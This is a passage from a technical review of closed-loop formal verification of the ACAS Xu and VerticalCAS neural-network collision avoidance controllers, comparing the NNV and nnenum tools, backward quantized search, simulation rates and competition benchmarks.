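The two tools computed matching paths in eight encounters but differed in Intruder Tail Chase and Head On Collision. In the head-on case, nnenum found only the clear of conflict advisory for the first set in the published plots, while NNV also found weak right near the middle of the set. In the tail chase, the advisories differed at the fifth step on both sides of the strip, and the ownship followed different paths.

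A tool can report an extra advisory without being wrong. NNV's sets are over-approximations, so a set could extend slightly into a region where the network commands weak right even though no real flight goes there. But the two programs would still agree on individual flights in that case, because simulating a flight from one exact starting point involves no sets.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues simulated 1,000 random starts per encounter in both programs. The table shows how much the ownship's positions and headings differed between the two.

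| Encounter | Sideways, mean (ft) | Sideways, largest (ft) | Forward, mean (ft) | Heading, mean | Heading, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Abeam | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.06 | below 0.001° | 0.006° |
| Intruder Tail Chase | 243 | 1,100 | 52 | 2.2° | 6.3° |
| Head On Collision | 72 | 271 | 15 | 0.4° | 1.4° |
| Each of the other seven | below 0.00000001 | below 0.00000001 | below 0.00000001 | practically 0° | practically 0° |

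The individual flights differ too, so over-approximation can't be the whole explanation.

These numbers appear to be averages over each flight. The ownship turns by 0, 3 or 6 degrees in each two-second control period, so at any decision the headings in the two programs can differ only by a multiple of 3 degrees, not by 1.4. If one program commanded a single extra weak turn and the headings stayed 3 degrees apart for half of the flight, the average would be 1.5 degrees. By the end of a flight, the positions must be farther apart than the table shows.

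The disagreement is also common, affecting at least 30% of the flights noticeably in each encounter. The means and standard deviations of the sideways differences imply this minimum. The standard deviation is 356 ft in the tail chase and 105 ft in the head-on case. If fewer flights had differed, each would have needed a larger difference to produce the same mean, and the standard deviation would have been higher.

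Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the programs use different solvers or slightly different models of the motion, and that small errors accumulate. This is unlikely, because in the seven encounters in the last row the positions agree to within a hundred-millionth of a foot, so both programs must move the aircraft in the same way. An error that small changes an advisory only if a flight passes extremely close to a boundary between two advisories, and flights from random starts would almost never do that. The disagreements more likely come from the step that converts positions and headings into the networks' inputs.

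Both encounters start with an angle at or near 180 degrees, where the scale jumps from π to −π. In the head-on case, this angle is the heading difference ψ, which is exactly 180 degrees until the ownship turns. A program can represent it as either π or −π. These values describe the same encounter but lie at opposite ends of the networks' input range, so a network may give them different scores.

In the tail chase, the angle that jumps is θ, the direction to the intruder. If the ownship starts 1,000 ft to the right of the intruder's line of flight, the intruder is 178.7 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose. The networks turn the ownship right, away from the line, and a single weak turn of 3 degrees takes θ past π, where it jumps to −π. Even at the edge of the strip, θ starts only 6.5 degrees from the jump, so a few turns are enough to cross it.

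In NNV's differential equations, these angles can run past π, so NNV has to bring them back into range afterward, while nnenum recalculates them from the positions and headings. In the 2021 version, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues rotated each encounter on the map to show that orientation does not affect the networks' advice, but they named the intruder tail chase as a case where it can affect NNV's computation.

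No one has confirmed this explanation. It would be easy to check by running both programs from the same starting point and comparing the networks' inputs at the first decision where the advisories differ.

Whatever the exact cause, the two programs contain slightly different versions of the closed loop. In these two encounters, each proof applies only to its own program's version, so the proofs don't confirm each other as they do in the other eight. The difference averages 1,100 ft over a flight, more than twice the distance that defines an NMAC. The verdicts still agree, probably because the aircraft pass so far apart.

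### Starts beyond the networks' range

How the tools handle distances beyond the networks' 60,760 ft limit may also explain the head-on case. That encounter and Right Isosceles both start beyond the limit, and neither version of the paper explains what the tools do there. In Bak and Tran's later work on the same networks, the command beyond the limit is always clear of conflict.

If nnenum's program had this rule in 2023 and NNV's did not, their commands could differ in the head-on encounter, where one decision comes when the aircraft are about 62,400 ft apart and the next at about 60,000 ft. At 62,400 ft, nnenum would command "clear of conflict" for every starting position, while NNV would run the network slightly beyond its range and might get "weak right" for some of them. The published plots show this kind of difference at about this point in the flight.

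The two programs agree almost perfectly on Right Isosceles, but this doesn't show that they use the same rule. They would agree even with different rules if the network itself outputs clear of conflict at long range. A difference in rules can't explain the disagreement on the tail chase, which starts well within range. The jump from π to −π could explain both disagreements.

The long distances also make these two encounters weaker tests. The aircraft are out of range for about the first 50 seconds of the head-on encounter and the first 30 seconds of Right Isosceles. If a tool applies the rule, the networks have no influence during that time. Otherwise, the proof can be valid, but it covers decisions that a real system should never rely on, because the networks were never trained to handle those inputs.

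### What nnenum's guarantee covers

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that both tools provide formal guarantees covering the networks and the nonlinear motion. Bak and Tran, who also worked on the comparison, call both sets of results sound but not complete. This description fits NNV's treatment of the motion better than nnenum's.

CORA bounds the error in the motion computed for NNV, but the published description of nnenum gives no such bound for its linear approximation. Strictly speaking, the soundness of nnenum's result therefore depends on an unproved assumption about that approximation's error.

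The missing bound would be easy to supply, because only the conversion to distance and angle is approximate in these encounters. Suppose every position in a set lies within r feet of its center, and the intruder is always at least ρ feet away. A linear formula that matches the true values and slopes at the center then has errors of at most

r² / (2ρ) feet in the distance

r² / (2ρ²) radians in the direction

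With r = 100 ft and ρ = 6,000 ft, that is 10 inches and 0.008 degrees. Widening the networks' inputs by these amounts would make the conversion rigorous.

Without such a margin, nnenum could assign a state very close to a boundary to the wrong advisory, follow it under the wrong command and miss the real flight. But it would also follow a neighboring state under the right command, so the missed flight would stay close to one nnenum had checked, unless the same error happened again at a later boundary. A missed NMAC is therefore very unlikely at these distances, but a strict guarantee would rule it out.

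Rounding also limits both tools. Bak and Tran note that the open-loop algorithms underlying closed-loop tools like these can lose soundness because computers round numbers.

In a later paper, *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues use nnenum only for the networks, noting that it does not account for the aircraft's motion by itself. At each step, nnenum finds the possible advisories, and a toolkit called Verse computes where the aircraft can go next. Verse uses simulated flights to estimate how quickly neighboring flights can move apart.

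The resulting bound is "probably approximately correct", which means, with high probability, it fails for only a small share of flights. This is weaker than CORA's bound, which is meant to hold for every flight. But unlike nnenum's linear formula, it comes with a measure of how wrong it might be.

### The comparison with symbolic intervals

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues claim to improve on symbolic interval analysis, based on the seven encounters in which the intruder approaches from the side. With star sets, they verified the whole starting region in all seven, in about the same time as in the other three encounters. They write that Clavière and colleagues could verify only 75% of the area for such directions and needed 10 to 100 times as long as for other directions.

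These percentages measure different things. The 75% is a share of all combinations of position and heading, while each strip has a single exact heading. If the seven strips were moved to the 8,000 ft circle, they would cover 0% of it by the earlier study's measure, even at the same speeds, because each strip would be a line with no area on a plot of position against heading.

The ten encounters also start at 5 to 15 times the earlier study's distance, use different speeds and leave out its one-second delay. No sound tool could have proved 100% of the earlier starting states safe, because some of them end in an NMAC. Checking the claim about computing time would require separate times for each encounter.

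In the French comparison of 2022, NNV's star sets were more precise than the interval program's sets, so they probably follow the closed loop more tightly. The comparison doesn't show how much of the unproved area at 8,000 ft could have been proved with star sets.

Running nnenum on the earlier study's 198,764 starting cells would be a fair test, but no one seems to have published such a run. The interval program took about 5 seconds per cell, using 24 processor cores. At the 172 seconds it took per strip, nnenum would be far too slow for that many cells, but it might match the interval program's speed because the cells are much smaller than the strips and the flights last at most 20 seconds.

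### The comparison with simulation

The 2023 paper also compares the computing time needed for a proof with that needed for Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many flights from random starting points. For each tool, it takes the number of flights that a computer could simulate in the tool's computing time and divides it by the area of the strip. The result is 0.13 simulations per square foot for nnenum and 114 for NNV.

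The strip has an area of 4 million square feet, so nnenum's proof takes as long as about 520,000 simulated flights and NNV's as long as about 456 million. Both figures imply roughly 0.3 milliseconds per flight. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that nnenum is preferable to simulation for these encounters, but they recommend running a small number of simulations as a first check and using formal tools for safety-critical systems.

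An engineer could still learn something from simulation. If none of 520,000 random flights ended in an NMAC, the engineer could be 95% confident that at most about 6 in a million starting positions lead to one, or about 23 square feet of this strip. If the simulations used as much computing time as NNV, the possible area would shrink to about 4 square inches. The real advantage of a sound proof over simulation is that it leaves no such area.

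Another reason nnenum's proof takes little computation is that only the ownship's two position coordinates vary in these encounters. If the headings and speeds varied too, the sets would have more dimensions and would probably need many more splits. The statistical statement would need no more flights, because 520,000 flights without an NMAC support the same 6-in-a-million limit for any set of starting states. But that limit is less informative when the dangerous states are extremely rare, and those are the states a proof is supposed to find.

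### What became of the ten encounters

The ten encounters have not become a standard test. By June 2026, Scopus listed 15 citations of the 2023 paper by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, and no later tool seems to have been tested on all ten. The 2021 version described plans for more closed-loop benchmarks, uncertainty in other variables and a more realistic aircraft model based on the F-16 fighter.

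Sheikhi and Bak took up part of this plan in 2023. They supplied simulation code with an F-16 model, but tested their eight new benchmarks with random simulations of the simpler Dubins model and did not reuse the ten encounters. They describe the earlier work as covering "only a few hundred feet of position uncertainty", which fits NNV's small starting squares in 2021 but not the later strips, which are 10,000 ft wide.

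MathWorks reused nine of the ten in a series of examples for the 2026 release of its software. The overview, *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, describes formal verification for the individual networks and scenario-based testing for the complete system, so the closed loop is simulated rather than formally verified.

MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* turns each of the nine encounters into a requirement that the aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other, leaving out only Head On Collision. All the tests pass, and in Left Abeam the aircraft never get closer than 6,000 ft. Each test starts from one fixed configuration, so the results don't cover the other positions in the strip. The example labels a requirement "verified" when it has passed its test.

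MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* changes two of the original encounters, Right Gaining and Left Closing. It moves the slow intruder from 43,736 ft away to 11,226 ft in Right Gaining and 10,000 ft in Left Closing, so that the aircraft collide after 100 seconds if neither turns. This makes both encounters real tests of collision avoidance. The new data for Right Gaining are slightly inconsistent, because the coordinates put the intruder 141 degrees to the right while the listed angle is still 135 degrees.

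The simulated aircraft also differ. The model in MathWorks' *Integrate ACAS Xu Neural Networks into Simulink* represents a fixed-wing drone whose autopilot flies it between waypoints unless it receives a turn command. The model runs in steps of 0.2 seconds, compared with the two-second control period of the 2023 study. It also handles distant intruders explicitly, using a monitor that rejects the networks' outputs whenever the distance to the intruder is outside their valid range.

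## Searching backward from collisions, 2022 to 2023

The proofs described so far follow the aircraft forward from chosen starting states, and none covers every position, heading and speed at which the ACAS Xu networks are meant to work. In 2022, Bak and Tran tried to cover all of these by working backward. Their program begins with every possible collision and computes, one second at a time, which earlier states could have led to it. They hoped to show that no valid starting state leads to a collision, but the program found flights in which the original networks steer the ownship into an NMAC.

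Searching backward from collisions leaves a smaller area to cover in the first step. An encounter can begin with the intruder anywhere beyond 60,760 ft, the limit of the networks' range, but a collision can occur only within 500 ft. The circle of the networks' range has nearly 15,000 times the area of the circle of collision positions.

### Rounding the state

The method also avoids analyzing the networks' ReLU units. In 2021, Jia and Rinard proposed rounding a network's inputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many possible inputs. A program can then check an open-loop property by running the network on each one. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few input variables.

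Bak and Tran applied this idea to the closed loop, but they rounded the state of the aircraft instead of the networks' inputs, and they left the networks' weights unchanged. A rounded state consists of five whole numbers: two for the intruder's position relative to the ownship, one for the ownship's heading and one for each aircraft's speed. The network receives the midpoint of the position cell, so every state in a cell gets the same advisory. With cells 500 ft wide, the position the network receives can be off by up to 354 ft.

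Rounding x and y produces straight-edged cells that a star set can represent exactly, whereas rounding distance and angle, which the networks take as inputs, would produce cells with curved edges.

The rounded system is finite, but even on the coarsest grid Bak and Tran used, the networks' full range contains about 66 billion combinations of rounded state, previous advisory and τ. The backward search needs to run the networks only on the combinations it reaches while working back from a collision.

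### One second back at a time

The networks' inputs describe position and heading only in relative terms, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of collision. They then divide all possible ownship positions, headings and speeds at that moment into cells.

With velocity components in place of headings, the state s changes at the rate A · s, where A is a fixed matrix for each advisory. The state one second earlier is then exactly e⁻ᴬ · s, where e⁻ᴬ is a matrix exponential. For an ownship at (x, y) with velocity components p and q and turn rate c in radians per second, this works out to:

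x_before = x − (sin c / c) · p − ((1 − cos c) / c) · q

y_before = y + ((1 − cos c) / c) · p − (sin c / c) · q

p_before = p · cos c + q · sin c

q_before = q · cos c − p · sin c

For an aircraft flying straight, this reduces to subtracting one second of motion.

Suppose the aircraft collide at the origin. The intruder is flying east at 800 ft/s, and the ownship is flying north at 500 ft/s after one second of strong left. One second earlier, the intruder was 800 ft west of the origin. The ownship was 500 ft south and 13 ft west of it, pointing 3 degrees to the right of north. The aircraft were about 932 ft apart. This sequence is possible only if one of the networks commands strong left in that earlier state.

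For each cell, the program repeats the following steps:

1. It applies e⁻ᴬ to the whole set of states, using the advisory just flown. The result is the set of possible predecessors.
2. If the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other, it adds one second to τ. If they are at the same altitude, τ stays at 0.
3. It lists every rounded state that overlaps the predecessor set.
4. It considers each of the five advisories that could have come before. That advisory and τ select a network, and the program runs it on every rounded state in the list. It keeps the states for which the network commands the advisory just flown.
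5. If a kept state lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the program has found a path from a valid start to a collision.
6. Otherwise it goes back another second. If it kept every rounded state, it continues with the whole set. If not, it cuts the set along the grid lines and continues with the pieces it kept.

A cell is safe when no predecessors remain. In theory a history could go back forever without reaching a valid start, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

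Unlike the forward methods, this search adds almost no states that the rounded system cannot reach. It adds some only at the start, where Bak and Tran enclose a range of headings and speeds in a five-cornered polygon because the range forms a slice of a ring, which has curved edges. For a slice 1.5 degrees wide at 1,200 ft/s, the polygon extends about 0.1 ft/s beyond the slice.

### What the two theorems cover

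Bak and Tran prove that the method is sound for the rounded (or "quantized") system. If the search finds every cell safe, no flight of that system leads from a valid start to a collision. To prove this, they assume that such a flight exists and follow it backward. Its final state lies in one of the cells. The state a second earlier lies in the predecessor set, and the network commands the right advisory there, so the program keeps that state. The same holds at every earlier second, so the search would have reached the flight's start and reported it.

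This theorem does not prove that the original system is safe, because rounding near a boundary between two advisories can change a left turn into a right turn, and the aircraft then follow different paths in the two systems. The theorem also covers separation only at whole seconds.

When the search finds an unsafe path, the program picks a starting point from it and replays the flight without rounding. If the replay ends in an NMAC, the original system is unsafe. If it doesn't, the program halves the grid spacing in position, speed or heading, taking these in turn, and searches again. In their second theorem, completeness, Bak and Tran prove that this process must end either with a proof that the quantized system is safe or with an NMAC in the original system.

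Bak and Tran's argument is strongest for collisions that small changes to the starting state would not prevent. Suppose all flights from a small ball of starting states receive the same commands and end in an NMAC. Each command transforms the states by an invertible matrix, so by the time of the collision the ball has become an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. A fine enough grid has a whole cell inside that ellipsoid. For collisions that a tiny change would prevent, which they call a less practical case, Bak and Tran rely on the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision.

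The procedure is not complete in the usual sense, because its two possible outcomes concern different systems. It can prove the quantized system safe and stop even though the original networks can still cause a collision.

Bak and Tran suggest solving this by installing the rounding on the aircraft. The quantized system would then be the real one, and the proof would apply to it. They expect rounding to degrade performance slightly, and note that such a controller behaves like a large lookup table, which might suit certification.

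### Four collisions

For the full attempt, Bak and Tran used a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. Four squares of 500 ft cover the collision circle. The ownship's speeds, 100 to 1,200 ft/s, need 11 ranges, the intruder's, 0 to 1,200 ft/s, need 12, and the headings need 240. There are five possible last advisories, and the aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or closing vertically. That makes

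4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 cells.

The program usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. Which path it found depended on the order in which it searched the cells. These paths also ended in an NMAC when replayed without rounding, so Bak and Tran did not have to refine the grid.

They publish in full four collisions that occur under the original networks, two from this attempt and two from narrower searches. In the next table, speeds are in ft/s and distances in feet. The last column, calculated geometrically from the starting states, shows how far apart the aircraft would have passed if the ownship had never turned.

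| Flight | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Starting distance | Distance at first turn command | Final distance | Without a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intruder | 140 | 1,113 | 62,001 | 59,661 | 309 | 493 |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61,462 | 54,540 | 254 | about 4,260 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 61,019 | 53,264 | 498.5 | about 4,700 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 60,960 | 35,436 | 471 | 75 |

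In the first flight, the intruder approaches from 63 degrees to the left. The networks command a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keep commanding right turns until the collision, 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran attribute this to the ownship's low speed. They suggest retraining the networks for a longer range or adding an advisory that forbids turning.

Neither remedy fits this flight well. Flying straight would also have ended in an NMAC, though only by 7 ft. The ownship didn't need more range either, because it had enough time to escape. If it had turned weak left for 20 seconds and then flown straight, the aircraft would have passed about 1,370 ft apart. The problem seems to be the direction of the turn rather than its timing.

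The second flight is the most troubling, because the networks create the danger. The intruder comes from behind and to the left, on a path that would cross behind the ownship and pass it on the right by more than 4,000 ft. The networks give "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then command right turns for almost all the rest of the flight. The ownship turns through 88 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

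Bak and Tran use this flight to criticize how engineers usually evaluate collision avoidance systems, which is to compare the number of NMACs in many simulations with and without the system. A system can do very well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

The third flight is a more extreme case of this. The aircraft start at different altitudes and reach the same altitude after 75 seconds. If the ownship flew straight, they would pass after 39 seconds, while still vertically separated, and would be about 56,000 ft apart when they reached the same altitude. But the networks turn the ownship right by 115 degrees, so it ends up flying in roughly the same direction as the intruder and is close to it when they reach the same altitude. Bak and Tran note that the ownship could apparently have avoided the collision if it hadn't kept turning right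 in the last few seconds.

This flight is an NMAC by only 1.5 ft, and ten of its decisions seem to come from the wrong network. Its trace shows the program switching networks at τ = 55 and τ = 35, which are the midpoints if the list of τ values contains 50, as printed in the paper. With the correct value of 40, the switches would come at 50 and 30. The correct network may well give the same advisories, but only rerunning the flight would confirm this. The other three flights take place at a single altitude and are not affected.

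In the fourth flight, the aircraft are on a collision course, and the networks first command a weak left turn, which is sensible and lasts 86 seconds. By then the intruder is almost directly behind the ownship, 4,852 ft away. As the ownship turns, the angle θ to the intruder passes −180 degrees and jumps to +179.4 degrees. In that same second, the command changes from weak left to strong right, and the ownship turns back across the intruder's path. This kind of jump in θ may also explain why NNV and nnenum disagreed.

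Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A calculation from the trace supports this, showing that the aircraft would have stayed about 700 ft apart if the ownship had continued its weak left turn.

### A proof for fast ownships

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They halved the grid spacing in position and speed, which gave 16 squares, 4 ranges of ownship speed and 24 of intruder speed. The full grid had about 3.7 million cells. The search classified every cell as safe after about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The slowest cell took 63 seconds.

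This proof is the first closed-loop result for these networks to cover every intruder speed from 0 to 1,200 ft/s and every direction of approach. Its practical value is limited because few unmanned aircraft fly that close to the speed of sound. It also applies only to the quantized system, and the part about aircraft at different altitudes presumably depends on the same list of τ values as the third flight.

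Just below this range, at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the quantized system was still safe for aircraft at the same altitude but unsafe when they started at different altitudes. Refining the grid led to the third flight. Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not give a proof, but it led to the fourth flight.

For comparison with HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, the values Julian and Kochenderfer had used. The backward search proved all 38,400 cells safe in 60.6 seconds of elapsed time, while the HorizontalCAS analysis had taken 227 CPU-hours. If all 128 processors were busy throughout, the search used about 2.2 CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth as much.

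The backward search achieved this on networks with twice as many units per layer, but its result covers only the system with rounded states. The older HorizontalCAS analysis covers networks that read the exact state. It can also reuse its cell labels when the assumptions about turn rates change, while the backward search would have to start again.

### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also checked whether ordinary simulation would have found the collisions. They simulated 1.5 million flights from random starts just outside the networks' range, with random directions, headings and speeds, and repeated this 100 times. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, an average of 17.07 flights in each batch of 1.5 million ended in an NMAC. When they were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, because the aircraft must then also meet just as they reach the same altitude.

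These numbers show that the networks usually work. If neither aircraft ever turned, about 0.26% of random starts at the same altitude would lead to an NMAC, or about 3,850 in each batch. A program that checks the distance once per second would miss some of those, but the networks must still have prevented over 99% of the NMACs.

The simulated collisions were also less varied than those from the backward search. At the same altitude, they involved slow ownships, averaging 133 ft/s, and fast intruders, averaging 998 ft/s. (Bak and Tran's text reverses slow and fast, but their figures are clear.) In 150 million flights, no simulated collision had an ownship faster than 452 ft/s or an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, but the backward search found collisions with an ownship at 882 ft/s and with an intruder at 390 ft/s.

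In simulated collisions between aircraft closing vertically, the fastest ownship flew at 343 ft/s, compared with 964 ft/s in the third flight. An engineer relying on simulation alone might have concluded that ownships flying faster than about 450 ft/s were safe.

### Ten safe encounters in an unsafe system

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported that the same networks were safe in all ten encounters they analyzed. Bak was an author of both papers. The two results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions.

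| | Ten encounters | Full backward search | Backward search, fast ownship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | ten strips of 10,000 by 400 ft, centered 43,736 to 120,000 ft from the intruder | anywhere beyond 60,760 ft | anywhere beyond 60,760 ft |
| Headings | one exact pair per encounter | all | all |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | ten exact values, 100 to 1,145.9 | 100 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
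| Intruder speed (ft/s) | ten exact values, 60 to 1,145 | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Control period | 2 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Altitude | same | same or closing vertically | same or closing vertically |
| System in the verdict | original networks | original networks, by replay | quantized system |
| Verdict | safe | unsafe | safe |

A single collision is enough to make the full system unsafe, and a proof for ten strips covers only flights that start inside them. All four published collisions start outside the strips.

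None of the ten encounters is close to the flight in which the networks turn the ownship back into the intruder's path. In that flight, the intruder is almost ten times as fast as the ownship, while the highest ratio among the ten is 2.9, in Left Gaining. The most similar encounter is Intruder Tail Chase, where the intruder is about twice as fast as the ownship and flies in exactly the same direction.

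The ten safe verdicts also agree with the simulations. Even if all 17 collisions per batch came from collision courses, the networks would fail on fewer than 1% of those courses, so ten picked at random would most likely all be safe.

The backward search partly supports two of the ten verdicts, those for Left Abeam and Right Isosceles. The ownship flies at 954.6 ft/s in Left Abeam and at 1,145.9 ft/s in Right Isosceles, and the quantized system was safe at equal altitude in the speed ranges that contain these values. The support is only partial because of the rounding and the different control periods.

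The control period alone could change whether the system is found safe. If the networks decide every two seconds instead of every second, each command lasts longer and the next decision is made in a different state, so a flight that ends in an NMAC with one period may avoid it with the other. The collisions therefore refute safety for a one-second loop, and the ten proofs hold for a two-second loop.

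### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak proposed eight problems, named T1 to T8, that are intermediate in difficulty between the ten narrow strips and the full range. The property to verify in each is that the aircraft never enter an NMAC. The intruder starts between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away and flies straight. The networks produce an advisory every second, and the ownship follows each one at once.

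The problems differ in which quantities may vary. The next table lists those quantities and the share of flights that ended in an NMAC when Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations of each problem. The last column covers flights in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder holds a constant turn. It gives the highest of four results, for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

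| | What varies | Fixed values (ft, ft/s, radians) | Same altitude (%) | Closing vertically (%) | Turning intruder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | v_int 1,019; ψ 3.93; v_own 111 | 0.2333 | 0 | 1.0607 |
| T2 | both speeds | ρ 62,053; ψ 1.11 | 0.5963 | 0 | 0.9920 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | ρ 62,137; v_int 695; v_own 109 | 0.2258 | 0 | 2.1898 |
| T4 | position and heading | v_int 1,194; v_own 133 | 0.0687 | 0.0003 | 0.4414 |
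| T5 | position and intruder's speed | ψ 4.29; v_own 113 | 0.0258 | 0.0005 | 0.2597 |
| T6 | heading and both speeds | ρ 62,560 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.1680 |
| T7 | position and both speeds | ψ 4.98 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0940 |
| T8 | position, heading and both speeds | none | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0599 |

The paper labels these rates both as percentages and as collisions per million simulations. They must be percentages, since a million simulations cannot produce 0.2333 collisions. T8 confirms this, because it has the same setup as Bak and Tran's simulations at equal altitude, and its rate of 0.0008%, or 8 collisions per million, is close to their rate of about 11 per million.

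All eight properties are false for an intruder at the same altitude, so they can test whether a tool finds collisions but not whether it can prove safety over the full ranges. A proof would need a smaller range or a different setup. Vertically closing aircraft may not provide that setup, because the zeros for them show only that collisions are rare, and the third flight is a possible counterexample to T8.

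In T1, where the ownship is slow and the intruder is fast, the networks prevent few NMACs on balance, or none, even though the NMAC rate is low. With the networks in control, 0.23% of random positions on the starting circle lead to an NMAC. If the ownship never turned, the rate would be about 0.26%, or somewhat less with one check per second.

One possible explanation is that the networks command nearly the same turn for all starts close to a collision course. The turn would then only change which starts end in a collision, preventing some collisions and causing others. To remove the danger, the networks would have to turn the ownship left for some starts and right for others, with the boundary between the two groups in the right place. The first two published flights fit this explanation, but no one has tested it.

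Sheikhi and Bak supply code for the Dubins model and for a model of the F-16 fighter. The F-16 model has 16 variables per aircraft, including its rotation, engine lag and the internal state of its low-level controllers. The F-16 has to bank before it can turn, so the code converts each advisory into a target bank angle that eventually produces the right turn rate. A verification tool would have to track 32 variables for two F-16s, and the equations are nonlinear.

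The proposal includes several other complications:

- Position measurements could be off by 100 ft.
- Weak turns could vary between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second, and strong turns between 2.8 and 3.2.
- Each command could take effect up to a quarter of a second late.
- The aircraft could change speed by up to 5 ft/s every second.
- The intruder could turn freely.

No network could pass the last of these at all speeds, because an intruder that is faster than the ownship and always turns toward it can force a collision. Sheikhi and Bak simulated only constant turns, which raised the collision rate for T8 from 0.0008% to between 0.04% and 0.06%.

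The paper's formula for θ is missing a factor of 2, which matters to anyone rebuilding the benchmark from the paper instead of the code. The formula uses the arctangent of (y_int − y_own) / (x_int − x_own + ρ), which gives only half the angle, so the arctangent needs to be doubled before the ownship's heading is subtracted.

Nobody seems to have published results from running a verification tool on T1 to T8. The yearly competition for closed-loop tools has not adopted them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 benchmarks, the same as the year before, and the only one about aircraft collision avoidance is VerticalCAS.

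The closest later result comes from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who applied their combination of nnenum and Verse to two random encounters with one-second decisions. The speeds and the intruder's starting state were exact, but the ownship could start up to 1,000 ft to either side. In the first encounter, with speeds of 148 and 579 ft/s, none of the computed sets touched the intruder's path, and the researchers concluded that the networks' decisions were safe. In the second, at 690 and 1,147 ft/s, about half of the sets crossed the path. This overlap does not establish a collision, because the two aircraft may reach the same point at different times.

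Bak has continued to work on rounding. His poster *CAREER* describes a project that began in August 2023 and aims to make the approach practical for control systems whose networks have few inputs. It proposes a new way to store sets, based on binary decision diagrams. These represent a set as a chain of yes-or-no tests and could hold a set with gaps or dents in one piece. Currently, whenever the network gives the wrong advisory in part of a predecessor set, the backward search has to cut the set into convex pieces and follow each one separately. The poster leaves open how to keep the diagrams small.

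## Vertical collision avoidance as the shared test, 2019 to 2026

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools, has included neural network controllers since 2019. Its collision avoidance test uses VerticalCAS, which commands climbs and descents, rather than ACAS Xu. Several tools report results on this test year after year, and since 2023 they have been run on the same hardware. The organizers call the competition friendly and do not rank the tools.

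### The VerticalCAS encounter

The state of an encounter consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the ownship's climb rate (v), a time (τ), and the previous advisory. The relative altitude h is negative when the intruder is lower. In VerticalCAS, τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, whereas in ACAS Xu it is the time until they lose vertical separation.

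There are nine advisories and nine networks, one network for each previous advisory. Each network takes h, v and τ as inputs, has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and outputs nine scores, the highest of which determines the new advisory. Each network has 100 hidden units and 1,949 weights and biases, compared with 300 and 13,305 in each ACAS Xu network.

The pilot responds to an advisory by accelerating up or down. The benchmark allows the following accelerations, defined as fractions of gravity (32.2 ft/s²).

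| Advisory | Vertical accelerations the pilot may choose (ft/s²) |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −4.0, 0 or 4.0 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −10.7, −9.4 or −8.1 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 8.1, 9.4 or 10.7 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or to 2,500 ft/min | −10.7 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or to 2,500 ft/min | 10.7 |

If an advisory other than clear of conflict repeats the previous one and the climb rate already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. With a the chosen acceleration, one second changes the state as follows:

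h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

τ′ = τ − 1

The competition reports print the last equation with a plus sign, but in their text τ decreases by one each second. They also give the advised climb rates in feet per second. The unit must be feet per minute, since 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, τ is 25, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The ownship is descending toward the intruder's altitude at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The property requires the altitude difference to exceed 100 ft after each of the next ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses.

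### The 2026 verdicts

Some tools cannot efficiently follow all of the pilot's choices, so the rules let a tool fix one choice per second. It can use either the middle acceleration every time or the "worst" one, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder. These two options, each run with four starting climb rates, give eight instances.

Sasaki and colleagues report results from CORA and CROWN-Reach on all eight instances, and from JuliaReach on the four with the middle acceleration. The last column of the table gives the smallest altitude difference at any whole second, calculated by hand for an ownship that starts 129 ft above the intruder and receives a climb advisory from the first second on.

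| Acceleration | Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Verdict of every tool | CORA (s) | CROWN-Reach (s) | JuliaReach (s) | Smallest difference by hand (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −19.5 | proved | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 | 108.8 |
| Middle | −22.5 | proved | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 | 102.8 |
| Middle | −25.5 | refuted | 0.065 | 0.030 | under 0.001 | 94.8 |
| Middle | −28.5 | refuted | 0.064 | 0.034 | under 0.001 | 85.8 |
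| Worst | −19.5 | proved | 0.118 | 0.269 | no entry | 106.1 |
| Worst | −22.5 | refuted | 0.061 | 0.204 | no entry | 97.7 |
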